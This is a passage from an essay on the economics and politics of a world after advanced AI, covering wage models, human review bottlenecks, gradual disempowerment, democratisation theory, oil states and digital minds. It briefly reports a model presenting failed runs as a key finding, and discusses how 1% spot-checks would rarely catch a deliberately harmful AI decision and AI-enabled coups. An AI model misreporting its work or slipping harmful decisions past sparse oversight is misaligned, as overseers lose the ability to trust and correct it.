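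*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. It assumes that AI learns to do every kind of valuable work using a finite amount of computing power, and that total computing power grows without limit. If replacing an hour of some kind of human work takes α units of computing power, then *L* human hours and *Q* units of computing power together do *L* + *Q*/α hours' worth of that work. Because the two contributions are added, either humans or computers could do the work alone.

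Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless that work also grows or its price rises without limit. His likely examples are energy and food production, science and national defence. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is supplementary. In the long run, the economy automates every bottleneck. If only humans did some bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and an extra hour of it would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers to do it. Humans may keep doing supplementary work, but only because so many people are available for it that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

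In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck. Let *Q* now be all the computing power in the economy, *C* the amount needed to replace every human worker, and *A* the output from one unit of computing power. Total output is then *A* × (*Q* + *C*). Total wages are *A* × *C*, so labour's share of income is *C*/(*Q* + *C*). If *A* is 1 and *C* is 100, workers earn half of all income when *Q* is 100. When *Q* reaches 9,900, they still earn 100, but that is 1% of the total.

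Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. If replacing a person's work takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing the work of eight billion people would take roughly 10^26 to 10^28 operations a second. If computing power doubled every year, computers would reach that total in 16 to 23 years, and ten years later labour's share of income could be at most 0.1%. The share would fall sooner if replacing a worker takes less computing than a brain does, and it may take far less.

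Yet total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to. They would produce output worth 1% of the old economy's total wages. In a competitive market, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already produce at least that much where they are. Since workers are paid what they produce, they must also earn at least that much.

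This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Suppose a farmer without AI can grow 10 units on a plot and pays 2 in rent. If an AI-run farm offers the landlord 15 for the same plot, the farmer can't afford to match that, and the old way of life is no longer available. Restrepo points out that wages and rents together would still rise, which helps farmers who own their land. He also expects AGI to expand the supply of some scarce resources.

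The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are more pessimistic about wages. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), says that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse once machines can do everything humans can. Wages may fall even earlier if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many workers for the remaining tasks. Restrepo's more hopeful result is about workers as a group, and he agrees that individuals can lose a lot. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is scarce, but if it is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, a profession's wage can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its members could do.

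A more basic doubt is that buyers want a human to do some kinds of work. Restrepo replies that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a superhuman medical system for their sick child because it wasn't human. His reply is persuasive for medicine and therapy, where people mostly want a result. But no amount of computing can produce a visit from a person's brother, so his first assumption fails for such goods.

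If people always spent 5% of their income on things that only humans can supply, labour's share of income could never fall below 5%. Suppose a hundred workers used to produce 1,000 units, or 10 each, and AI raises output to 100,000. The workers' 5% would then be 5,000 units, or 50 each. Whether human wages rise with output therefore depends on what buyers want as well as on what machines can do. A few famous singers might still receive most of the money paid to workers.

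### What present AI can and can't do

Today's AI doesn't satisfy Restrepo's first assumption. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for human employees. Epoch counts that as failure because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. One model ran an experiment with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about AI.

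A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another round with newer models. Again, none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. But Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is.

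AI does a large part of the work in software, but humans limit how much of it reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied 100,000 developers who used successive generations of AI tools. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. More apps reached the app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

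Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese article on the same study, reports an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, such as checking and distributing the code. The elasticity measures how well one can replace the other, and 0 would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions. In the standard formula, if both start out equally important and the human part stays the same, doubling the code raises final output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code can add.

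*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar limit in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code review took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such limits to set the pace of change. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years.

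All this is good evidence that humans will remain necessary for longer than you would expect from benchmark scores, but weak evidence that they will remain necessary permanently. Human review is now a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, and his model implies that automating such work eventually brings the largest gains. Demirer and colleagues also expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks they found. The human bottlenecks most likely to last are those that people choose to keep.

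### Keeping humans necessary by law

A government could reserve some work for humans, and how much people would lose depends on which work it chooses. Suppose a hundred people have machines that can do everything. If only humans may wait tables, slower service and lost free time might amount to a loss of 1,000 units a year. If instead a human must approve all goods before sale, and each person can approve 200 units a year, output can't exceed 20,000 units a year.

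| What machines could produce in a year | Loss if only humans may wait tables | Loss if humans must approve all goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 1,000 (10%) | None |
| 100,000 units | 1,000 (1%) | 80,000 (80%) |
| 1,000,000 units | 1,000 (0.1%) | 980,000 (98%) |

The restaurant law becomes cheap as the economy grows, but it doesn't make humans necessary. If all the waiters stayed at home, everyone else could repeal the law and eat just as well. The approval law does make humans necessary, so its cost keeps growing. If the number of people and how fast they work are fixed, an economy that can't run without them can't grow without limit. The strong version of human relevance, applied to work, is therefore incompatible with the strong version of abundance.

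The weak version of abundance is easier to reconcile with necessary human work. With 20,000 units, each person has 200 a year, and a society might be content to stop there. But this choice may be unstable, because a neighbouring country without the law could grow fifty times as rich and use that wealth to attract the first country's citizens or threaten its independence. There may be other reasons to require human approval of some decisions, such as keeping governments dependent on their citizens, but it is a very expensive way to provide jobs.

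Without wages, people would need an income from somewhere else. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, roughly two thirds of what the world now produces. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would take less than 7% of it. That would be easily affordable, but the owners of the machines would still have to agree to it, or a government would have to make them.

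### Purpose when no task needs doing

An income doesn't replace everything that work provides. Restrepo observes that work has also given people the sense that others would miss them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI it would hardly change. But the loss to each person is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a single bookkeeper's retirement has no noticeable effect on the economy today either. The people who miss her are her colleagues, who may have liked her for reasons unrelated to her work.

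In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits and society is well governed, so that no practical problem still needs human effort. He calls the end of paid jobs shallow redundancy. People could then fill their days with sport, study, shopping and raising children. Under deep redundancy, many of these activities would lose their practical point too. Someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead. Someone who studies a language could have the knowledge put directly into her brain, and an AI that knew a shopper's taste could choose better curtains than she would. A machine might even be better than parents at many of their tasks.

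Bostrom doesn't conclude that such a life would be empty, since people could still have pleasure, and experiences of beauty and understanding far richer than today's. But many readers will doubt that this is enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Bostrom's other answers therefore concern what people could do.

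One answer is that people can do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that would defeat the purpose. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still enjoy chess. Amodei's bike ride up a mountain is similar. Suits thought that only games would be left in a utopia, but the book's hero fears that most people would find life worthless if they learned that everything they did was a game.

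A related difficulty is that people can remove obstacles they have chosen for themselves. A novelist who has decided to write without AI knows that it could finish the chapter in a second. Groups can make such constraints firmer. For example, a village could agree to farm without machines for a year, so that each family's food really depends on the others. Letting members go to a modern hospital whenever they are ill would make the undertaking less serious, but most would accept that trade-off. A village that banned medicine would have higher stakes and probably a deeper sense of purpose, but its children would bear the risk without having chosen it. The most serious artificial purposes therefore conflict with safety and with the right to leave.

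Bostrom also points to purposes that come from relationships and traditions. A grandmother wants a drawing by her own grandchild, and a better drawing by a machine wouldn't replace it. Someone may want to keep a promise to a dead friend in person, or to sing in a choir that his family has belonged to for generations. These purposes are not games, because other people want that particular person to act. The same preference for a human can keep wages above the cost of computing, but these purposes don't require anyone to pay. The preference would disappear only if people came to prefer the company of machines.

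These answers show that the weak version of human relevance can survive abundance. They don't help a doctor whose purpose is to cure people who would otherwise die. If machines cure them all, she loses that purpose, and no game replaces it. Her loss is real, but it would be wrong to keep the disease for her sake. She has no good reason to want that either, because a doctor who cares about her patients would rather see them well tomorrow than have them wait for her to cure them.

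### Goods that abundance can't multiply

Competition will also give people something to strive for, because abundance can't satisfy every desire. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which growth can provide to everyone, from positional goods, which are scarce by nature or by definition, such as a quiet cottage by a famous lake, a top job or a degree that impresses employers. He compared people pursuing positional goods to a crowd in which nobody sees better because everybody is standing on tiptoe.

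Suppose a hundred families each offer up to a fifth of their income for one of ten lakeside cottages. The ten richest get them. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer, the price also rises about a hundredfold and the same ten families get the cottages. Competition can even leave everyone worse off. If a hundred candidates for ten posts each study for two extra years to impress the employer, a total of 200 years, the same ten may still get the posts.

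A shortage of lakeside cottages is a resource limit that building another lake might ease. A desire for rank is different, because no technology can make two people both the richest person in the world. But people can care about different rankings. Nozick observed that people base their self-esteem on comparisons with others, and saw a remedy in having many things to be good at. If the 1,000 people in a town all compare wealth, only ten can be in the top ten. If they take 200 pursuits seriously, there are 2,000 top-ten places, or two per person on average. Pluralism therefore helps with a problem that abundance can't solve, as long as no single ranking dominates.

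When the good is a fixed piece of land, a tax can't give everyone a lakeside cottage, but it can spread the gains from the rising price to more than ten families. Taxing the plots doesn't reduce their number, and the revenue could go to the families who will never live there.

### Who shapes what people want

The discussion so far has taken people's wants as given and considered whether abundance can meet them. But a company that can supply everything people want has a reason to make them want more, and AI may become very good at creating new wants. That would undermine the main formal argument for markets, the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. The theorem says that a competitive market leads to a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. It assumes, among other things, that everything people care about has a price and that nobody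 is powerful enough to set prices.

To prove this, suppose another possible outcome would be better for Anna and no worse for anyone else. Anna's goods in that outcome must cost more than she can spend, because otherwise she would have bought them. Everyone else's goods must cost at least what they spend now, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better. So the other outcome costs more in total than the present one. But competitive firms already produce whichever possible combination of goods is worth the most at current prices, so the other outcome is impossible.

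Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that this proof assumes people's preferences are their own and that whoever chooses is also the one whose welfare counts. Perrier proves a version of the theorem for economies with AI by adding conditions that make these assumptions explicit. The most important condition is that nobody may manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or formation of preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions control it.

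For example, suppose Anna values an evening with friends at $20 and an evening with an AI companion at $3. The companion costs $5 and seeing her friends is free, so she sees her friends. The company that sells the companion then uses what it knows about her to make her anxious around people, until she values the companion at $30 and her friends at $2. She now pays $5 for the companion. Compared with seeing her friends, this leaves her $23 better off by her new preferences and $22 worse off by her old ones. Every market clears, but the theorem can't show that the market has served her unless someone first decides which preferences count. Perrier holds that satisfying a preference someone else has induced isn't equivalent to satisfying one a person formed herself.

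Another of Perrier's conditions concerns AI agents that shop or negotiate for people, like those in Krier's proposal. An agent may misjudge what its owner wants, but small errors do limited harm. If its valuation of every purchase she can afford is within $3 of her own, its choice is worth at most $6 less to her than the best option, since it may overrate its choice by $3 and underrate the best option by $3. However, a company that shapes what she wants can harm her even if the agent follows her wishes exactly.

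Perrier's conditions are sufficient for an efficient outcome but not necessary. If a company manipulates people, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but the outcome may still be efficient. Efficiency is also a modest standard. Harbour, the imaginary world in which one person owns the factory and keeps its output, meets it because any change that helped the others would leave the owner worse off. And the conditions don't specify where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which is as hard to decide for adults who talk to machines as for communities that bring up children.

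Perrier suggests the usual remedies for harm that prices don't reflect, such as taxes, liability and regulation. A tax would have to equal the harm, and nobody can easily measure how much worse off Anna is. A simpler rule would ban AIs that advise or befriend people from earning anything on what those people then buy. Britain similarly banned financial advisers in 2013 from taking commission on the investments they recommend. Under such a rule, officials wouldn't have to decide which of Anna's preferences are authentic. But it wouldn't help her if the companion itself is the product, because its maker then profits directly from her loneliness.

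## Human political control when states no longer depend on people

Rules that protect Anna from the company work only if a government has some reason to enforce them. Governments now have a strong reason, because they depend on what people like her produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason. People could then permanently lose control of their governments even if nobody stages a coup and every AI system does what its owner wants.

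### How influence could drain away

People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because both depend on people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it. This influence over states takes three main forms.

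| What states need people for | How the need protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A government gains when its citizens are educated and productive | Most revenue comes from AI-run companies |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and rulers dare not harm the families they come from | Machines keep order |
| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement when they apply the rules | AI drafts, interprets and applies the law |

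Competition then pushes governments and companies to replace people, even if nobody wants the overall result. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't, and a company that keeps human workers faces the same risk. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice and the state can safely ignore a strike.

When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If the government instead taxes these companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land or energy, because machines put both to more profitable use.

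David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." That is a fair description of much of history, but modern democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight. This suggests that votes can protect people the state doesn't need. Pensioners are an imperfect test, though, because they have working children who would object if the payments stopped.

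*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unrest might interrupt that progress. Whether unrest would help people keep their influence depends on how rulers respond, which economists have a theory about.

### Why elites share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that democracy arises when a rich elite fears a revolution and extends the vote because it has no cheaper way to prevent one.

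Suppose a country has ten rich people and ninety poor ones. It produces 900 units a year, of which the rich receive half (45 each) and the poor the other half (5 each). A revolt would always succeed and give the poor all output, but permanently reduce it by 30%. Each poor person would then receive 7 units a year, so the poor would gain by revolting. In the version of the model that Acemoglu (2024) presents in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, the poor gain from a revolt only if the rich's share of income, here 50%, exceeds the share of output that the revolt destroys.

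Payments from the rich may not prevent a revolt. Suppose the poor can organise one in only one year out of ten, perhaps during a recession. The rich have no reason to pay in the other nine years. Even if they gave up their whole income in every dangerous year, each poor person would average only 5.5 units, less than they could get by revolting. Giving the poor the vote solves this commitment problem because they can then set taxes every year. Suppose they would take half of the rich's income and no more, because higher taxes would shrink output. Each poor person then has 7.5 units, and the rich keep 225 in total.

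The rich could also use force. Suppose that each year they spend 60 units on police and soldiers and lose 240 in profits because people strike or work badly under curfew. They would keep only 150, so they would be better off conceding the vote. The next table shows how AI could change that choice if incomes stayed the same.

| What AI does | Cost of repression | Rich keep if they repress | Rich keep if everyone votes | Cheaper for the rich |
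|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 150 | 225 | The vote |
| Cuts the cost of policing by 90% | 246 | 204 | 225 | The vote |
| Replaces the workers | 60 | 390 | 225 | Repression |
| Both | 6 | 444 | 225 | Repression |

With these numbers, robot police alone don't make repression worthwhile, because the rich still need people to come to work. Once machines do the work, repression is worthwhile even with human police. Automated weapons could also remove the poor's reason to revolt. If a revolt would destroy 60% of output, each poor person would end up with 4 units, less than they already have. The rich would then face no threat of revolt and could keep all 450 units without making concessions or repressing anyone.

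Incomes would probably become more unequal, since owners would receive most of what machines produce. In the model, greater inequality makes revolt more attractive to the poor but democracy more expensive for the rich, because voters choose higher taxes. Acemoglu finds that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

The theory fits some important cases. Acemoglu and Robinson cite evidence that Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote largely in response to unrest. Argentina gave all men the vote in 1912 but lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Some economists instead think elites extended the vote because buying support with favours had become too expensive, and others think elites wanted a better-educated workforce. AI would remove the workforce motive but not necessarily the other one. The model also treats the rich as a single actor who cares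 only about income, but real elites are divided, and some members believe in democracy.

Established democracies have an advantage because someone would first have to take the vote away, but the rich may not need to do that. In another model from the same lectures, a small elite can spend money on political influence. Suppose the elite has ten members, each unit of money buys one unit of power, and the vote gives ordinary citizens 20 extra units of power. Each member then spends 2 more units, and the elite wins as often as before. This happens only if winning is valuable enough and democracy doesn't limit what money can buy. Under those conditions, elections continue but change little, which is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

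Besides making concessions or using repression, rulers could use AI to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models leaders who need majority support for policies they can't yet foresee. These leaders gain from a divided public because they then have fewer people to persuade. If 51% of voters oppose a plan, the leader can pass it by persuading 2% of voters, but if 80% oppose it, the leader has to persuade 31%. Cheaper persuasion therefore leads to more division. Competition can reverse this, because a leader who expects to lose office may prefer a united public that rivals can't easily sway.

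### Evidence from oil states

The closest historical parallel is a government funded mainly by oil. Oil brings in a lot of money but employs few people, so rulers can pay for an army and public services without taxing anyone much.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he allowed for other differences, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. That fits the argument about labour, since farming employs many more people for the same value of exports. But farming income also goes mostly to private owners, so the comparison can't show whether employment or government revenue makes the difference.

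Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. One is that governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say. Another is that these governments can afford stronger security forces. The third is that growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that usually encourage democracy.

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result, arguing that oil and dictatorship might go together for other reasons. A badly governed country, for example, may develop no other industry and so look dependent on oil. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether each country became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no sign that oil held democracy back.

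In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person.

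This is good evidence that oil money in a government's hands helps dictatorships last. Andersen and Ross got the same result with every dividing year they tried between 1982 and 1990, so it's unlikely that they chose the year to suit their conclusion. But the effect isn't universal. Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*.

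Comparing AI to oil may understate one danger. Even the richest oil monarch needs soldiers who will obey orders, but AI might make human soldiers unnecessary.

In another respect, the comparison may overstate the danger. Most of the evidence is about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and there is much less on whether democracies collapse when they become rich in oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although fuel exports were about 13% of its economy in 1995. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example can't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

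The oil evidence favours paying AI profits directly to citizens, under rules that a government can't easily change. AI profits currently go to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that took over these profits and handed out incomes at its own discretion would resemble the oil states after 1980, when the harm to democracy appeared. But if a few companies keep the profits, their owners can buy influence.

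### Human control or better decisions

Even if a government wanted to keep humans in charge, human review could make its decisions worse if AI made better decisions than people. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 990 right. An official reviews every decision and corrects five of the ten mistakes, but she also wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions, which adds about 30 new mistakes. The total rises from 10 to about 35. Approving everything would keep it at 10, but then she would have no influence on the outcome. Her review improves the result only if she wrongly reverses fewer than five correct decisions.

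AI systems can also make decisions faster than people can review them. If a system decides 100,000 claims a day and each review takes an hour, the government needs 12,500 reviewers working eight hours a day to check them all. Checking a random 1% instead would measure the system's average accuracy very well, but if the system made a single deliberately harmful decision, the check would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

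Duvenaud expects politicians to become channels for turning AI advice into law. He thinks this could serve voters better at first, because good politicians already rely on advisers. But a minister controls a plan only if it would have been different had she wanted something else, and if she can tell whether it does what she asked. Signing a plan she can't understand doesn't give her control, even if the law requires her signature.

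Citizens could control a government run largely by AI without understanding every step it takes. They could set its aims and judge it by results such as child deaths or hospital waiting times, much as taxi passengers choose a destination and can see whether they have arrived. This works badly when results arrive too late or people can't observe them. For example, voters may never learn whether an AI system's warning of an attack justified a war. Independent AI systems could criticise the warning, but people would then have to choose between arguments they couldn't follow, as juries sometimes do with expert witnesses.

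If AI has better judgement than people, the strong version of self-government, in which humans decide every important public question, means accepting worse decisions. Some people would accept this because they value governing themselves. The weak version, in which citizens can choose and remove those who govern, has much smaller drawbacks. A law requiring human approval of all goods would hold back the whole economy, but a parliament that decides fifty basic questions a year need not. A month of debate about changing the constitution does little harm, whereas a minute's delay in stopping a missile could be disastrous.

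The remaining difficulty is competition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies have more reason to evade a rule on human oversight the more it costs them. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will keep promising human oversight and then fail to deliver it, whichever party wins. That prediction could be wrong, and a short list of decisions reserved for humans should be easier to defend than a general rule, because it gives up less competitive advantage.

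### Could owners stay in charge?

People who lose their jobs might keep their influence as shareholders. If humans own the machines, the profits go to humans, who can spend them on whatever they value, including politics.

Duvenaud replies that ownership has failed to protect powerful people before. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power, and many of their successors kept the title but became figureheads.

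Suppose citizens own companies worth 100, which grow 5% a year, while a few founders own new companies worth 10, which grow 15% a year. Citizens start with 91% of the total. After thirty years their companies are worth 432 and the founders' are worth 662, so the citizens' share has fallen to about 39%, even though nobody has taken anything from them. A fund that automatically bought part of every new company could prevent this. A reader's comment on MacAskill's post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* mentions a similar proposal from the Foresight Institute, in which public funds would own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens.

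The example of the monarchs is less gloomy than Duvenaud suggests. The British royal family lost its power but still lives in palaces, whereas revolutionaries executed the French king and the Russian tsar. Losing power left all of these families dependent on others' decisions, and some were lucky. Humanity might be lucky too, since keeping everyone comfortable would take only a small part of a much larger economy.

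However, property is only as safe as the courts and police that protect it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, asked why AI systems would bother to take the little that humans need when space holds vastly more. Duvenaud compared humans to monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives next to the trees gains by clearing a few more. On this view, secure property requires an authority strong enough to restrain everyone who would gain by taking it, and humans would need some influence over that authority.

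### Could AI represent each person?

Duvenaud considers loyal AI advisers the best reason for hope. These advisers could warn people early that they were losing influence, explain which policies would help, and organise millions of people at once. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests as fast as the systems around them operate.

In the example of the rich and the poor, such delegates could change the outcome even without a vote. If they helped the poor organise a revolt every year instead of one year in ten, the rich would have to pay the poor every year. Payments of 2 units each would match what a revolt offers and cost the rich 180 in total, less than the 225 they would lose under democracy. The poor would have lasting bargaining power but no formal say. This works only as long as a revolt could succeed, and delegates can't make a strike effective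 if nobody needs the strikers.

Governments may not allow such delegates. Most people agree that an AI system shouldn't help its owner build a bomb, but rulers may also forbid it to organise an effective protest. Duvenaud thinks officials could end up with fully loyal systems while everyone else gets restricted ones. He also fears that people without jobs would become full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get an income. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing power just as they became better at causing trouble, and Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down.

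### Could a constitution lock in people's influence?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests acting early. In their model, the poor are powerful only briefly and use that time to gain a lasting right to vote. People today are in a similar position if AI will later make them unnecessary to states. Duvenaud describes a race between humanity's improving ability to coordinate and its declining influence. Agreements made before humans lose that influence could still include them.

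But a constitution that only guarantees elections could leave people with little real power, as the model of the ten landowners' spending shows. It also has to limit the political use of money, force and persuasion between elections. In Acemoglu's model, democracy gives citizens more control once it makes it more expensive for the elite to buy political influence. Strict rules on lobbying and on who may command automated police are therefore at least as important as the right to vote.

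A constitution could also make the government depend on its citizens by law, as governments once depended on them for taxes and soldiers. MacAskill proposes that major new institutions should expire unless someone renews them. If only a popular vote could renew the government's authority over its AI systems, citizens could withdraw that authority by doing nothing. They would have few decisions to approve, so this would slow the government and reduce output only a little. It could also coexist with a fund that pays citizens directly.

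This seems the best available way to combine abundance with the weak version of self-government. Without such measures, the combination is possible but probably unstable, because rulers gain from ending it and nobody can easily stop them. The proposal still has a serious gap, because the expiry date has no effect if a ruler can order the machines to keep working after a vote fails. Preventing this would require systems that refuse illegal orders from the people who run them, the same unproven safeguard needed to prevent an AI-enabled coup.

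## Freedom to create new minds, high living standards and equal votes

A fund that pays every citizen and a vote that restrains the government both depend on counting people. This is easy while a new citizen takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, but digital minds could multiply much faster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, and that a copy of an adult mind is an adult from the start. They assume that such minds could be conscious and have interests that count as much as a human's. If so, three goals can't all last: freedom for everyone to create as many minds as they like, a guaranteed share of resources for every mind, and a good life for every mind.

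### Why resources can't keep up

Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that has expanded for *t* years can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, whose volume grows with the cube of *t*. If matter were equally dense everywhere, ten times as many years would bring at most a thousand times the resources. Copying can multiply the population by the same factor every year, and this exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth in resources.

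Suppose that in year 10 of the expansion each mind has a million times the resources it needs for a good life. From then on the number of minds doubles every year, while the frontier moves outward at the speed of light.

| Year | Minds (year 10 = 1) | Resources within reach (year 10 = 1) | Each mind's share, in multiples of what a good life takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 8 | 7,800 |
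| 30 | 1 million | 27 | 26 |
| 40 | 1.1 billion | 64 | 0.06 |

Each mind's share falls below what a good life requires in year 36. If each mind had started with another million times more, or needed only a millionth as much, the shortfall would come in year 58. If the population instead grew 1% a year, the share would rise for about three centuries and take about 1,500 years to fall back to its starting level. Because fast population growth brings the shortfall so early, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run, and not just in the very long run.

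In practice, the doubling would stop once nobody could get hardware for another copy, but life could be grim by then. Shulman and Bostrom expect that wages could fall to the cost of running a machine if people keep making minds as long as each one earns enough to cover its cost. Humans and older digital minds might not be able to live on those wages. Owners might also keep erasing minds to run newer ones on the same hardware.

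This would happen even if most people showed restraint. If one mind in a billion copies itself every year and its copies do the same, after thirty years there will be as many of them as everyone else. This is selection for growth again, but much faster.

New minds would reduce a basic income early on. Suppose a million digital minds, doubling in number every year, also draw on the $80 trillion fund that would pay every human $10,000 a year. After ten years there would be about a billion of them, and the annual payment would fall to about $8,900. After twenty years there would be about a trillion, and the payment would be $76, which might keep a digital mind running but not a human. The new minds would add to output, but if their wages only covered their running costs, they would have nothing left to tax, and the fund would need money from whoever owns the land, energy and hardware.

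### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Paying according to need instead of equally would leave humans even less. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Such minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, so they would have many more years of experience in one calendar year.

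These minds might also enjoy life more. Human pleasures fade as people get bored or full, and engineers could remove these limits. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can stop an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal can help it reproduce by as much. Engineers could perhaps build minds whose pleasures are as intense as human agony. This is speculative, but the minds' low living costs and fast thinking don't depend on it.

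Nozick invented the "utility monster", a being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose, as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require giving it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most other moral views face a milder version of the problem, because they also give some weight to how much good a resource does. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on their paper, objects that they conflate a single mind whose claim outweighs a human's with many ordinary minds whose claims do so only when combined. The distinction matters for policy because a limit on copying keeps the number of minds down but doesn't address a single mind whose claim is a thousand times as strong as a human's.

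Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could keep 0.01% of all resources and still be far richer than today, while digital minds took the rest. They think the harder task is to make such a deal last once humans are a tiny minority.

### Copied voters

Suppose eight billion humans and a million digital minds have one vote each. The digital minds all agree with one another, and their number doubles every year. They have a majority after thirteen years. Requiring a two-thirds majority would delay them by one year. If copying takes an hour instead and the hardware is ready, they reach a simple majority in thirteen hours.

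If people can freely create minds and each mind gets an equal vote, the party that copies its supporters fastest wins, whatever anyone else thinks of its programme, and its rivals have to copy theirs too or lose. The winners can rewrite property law and the rules of the fund, so any promise to humans lasts only as long as the new majority wants to keep it. Arrow's theorem takes the list of voters as given, so finding a better way to combine their rankings wouldn't solve this problem. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

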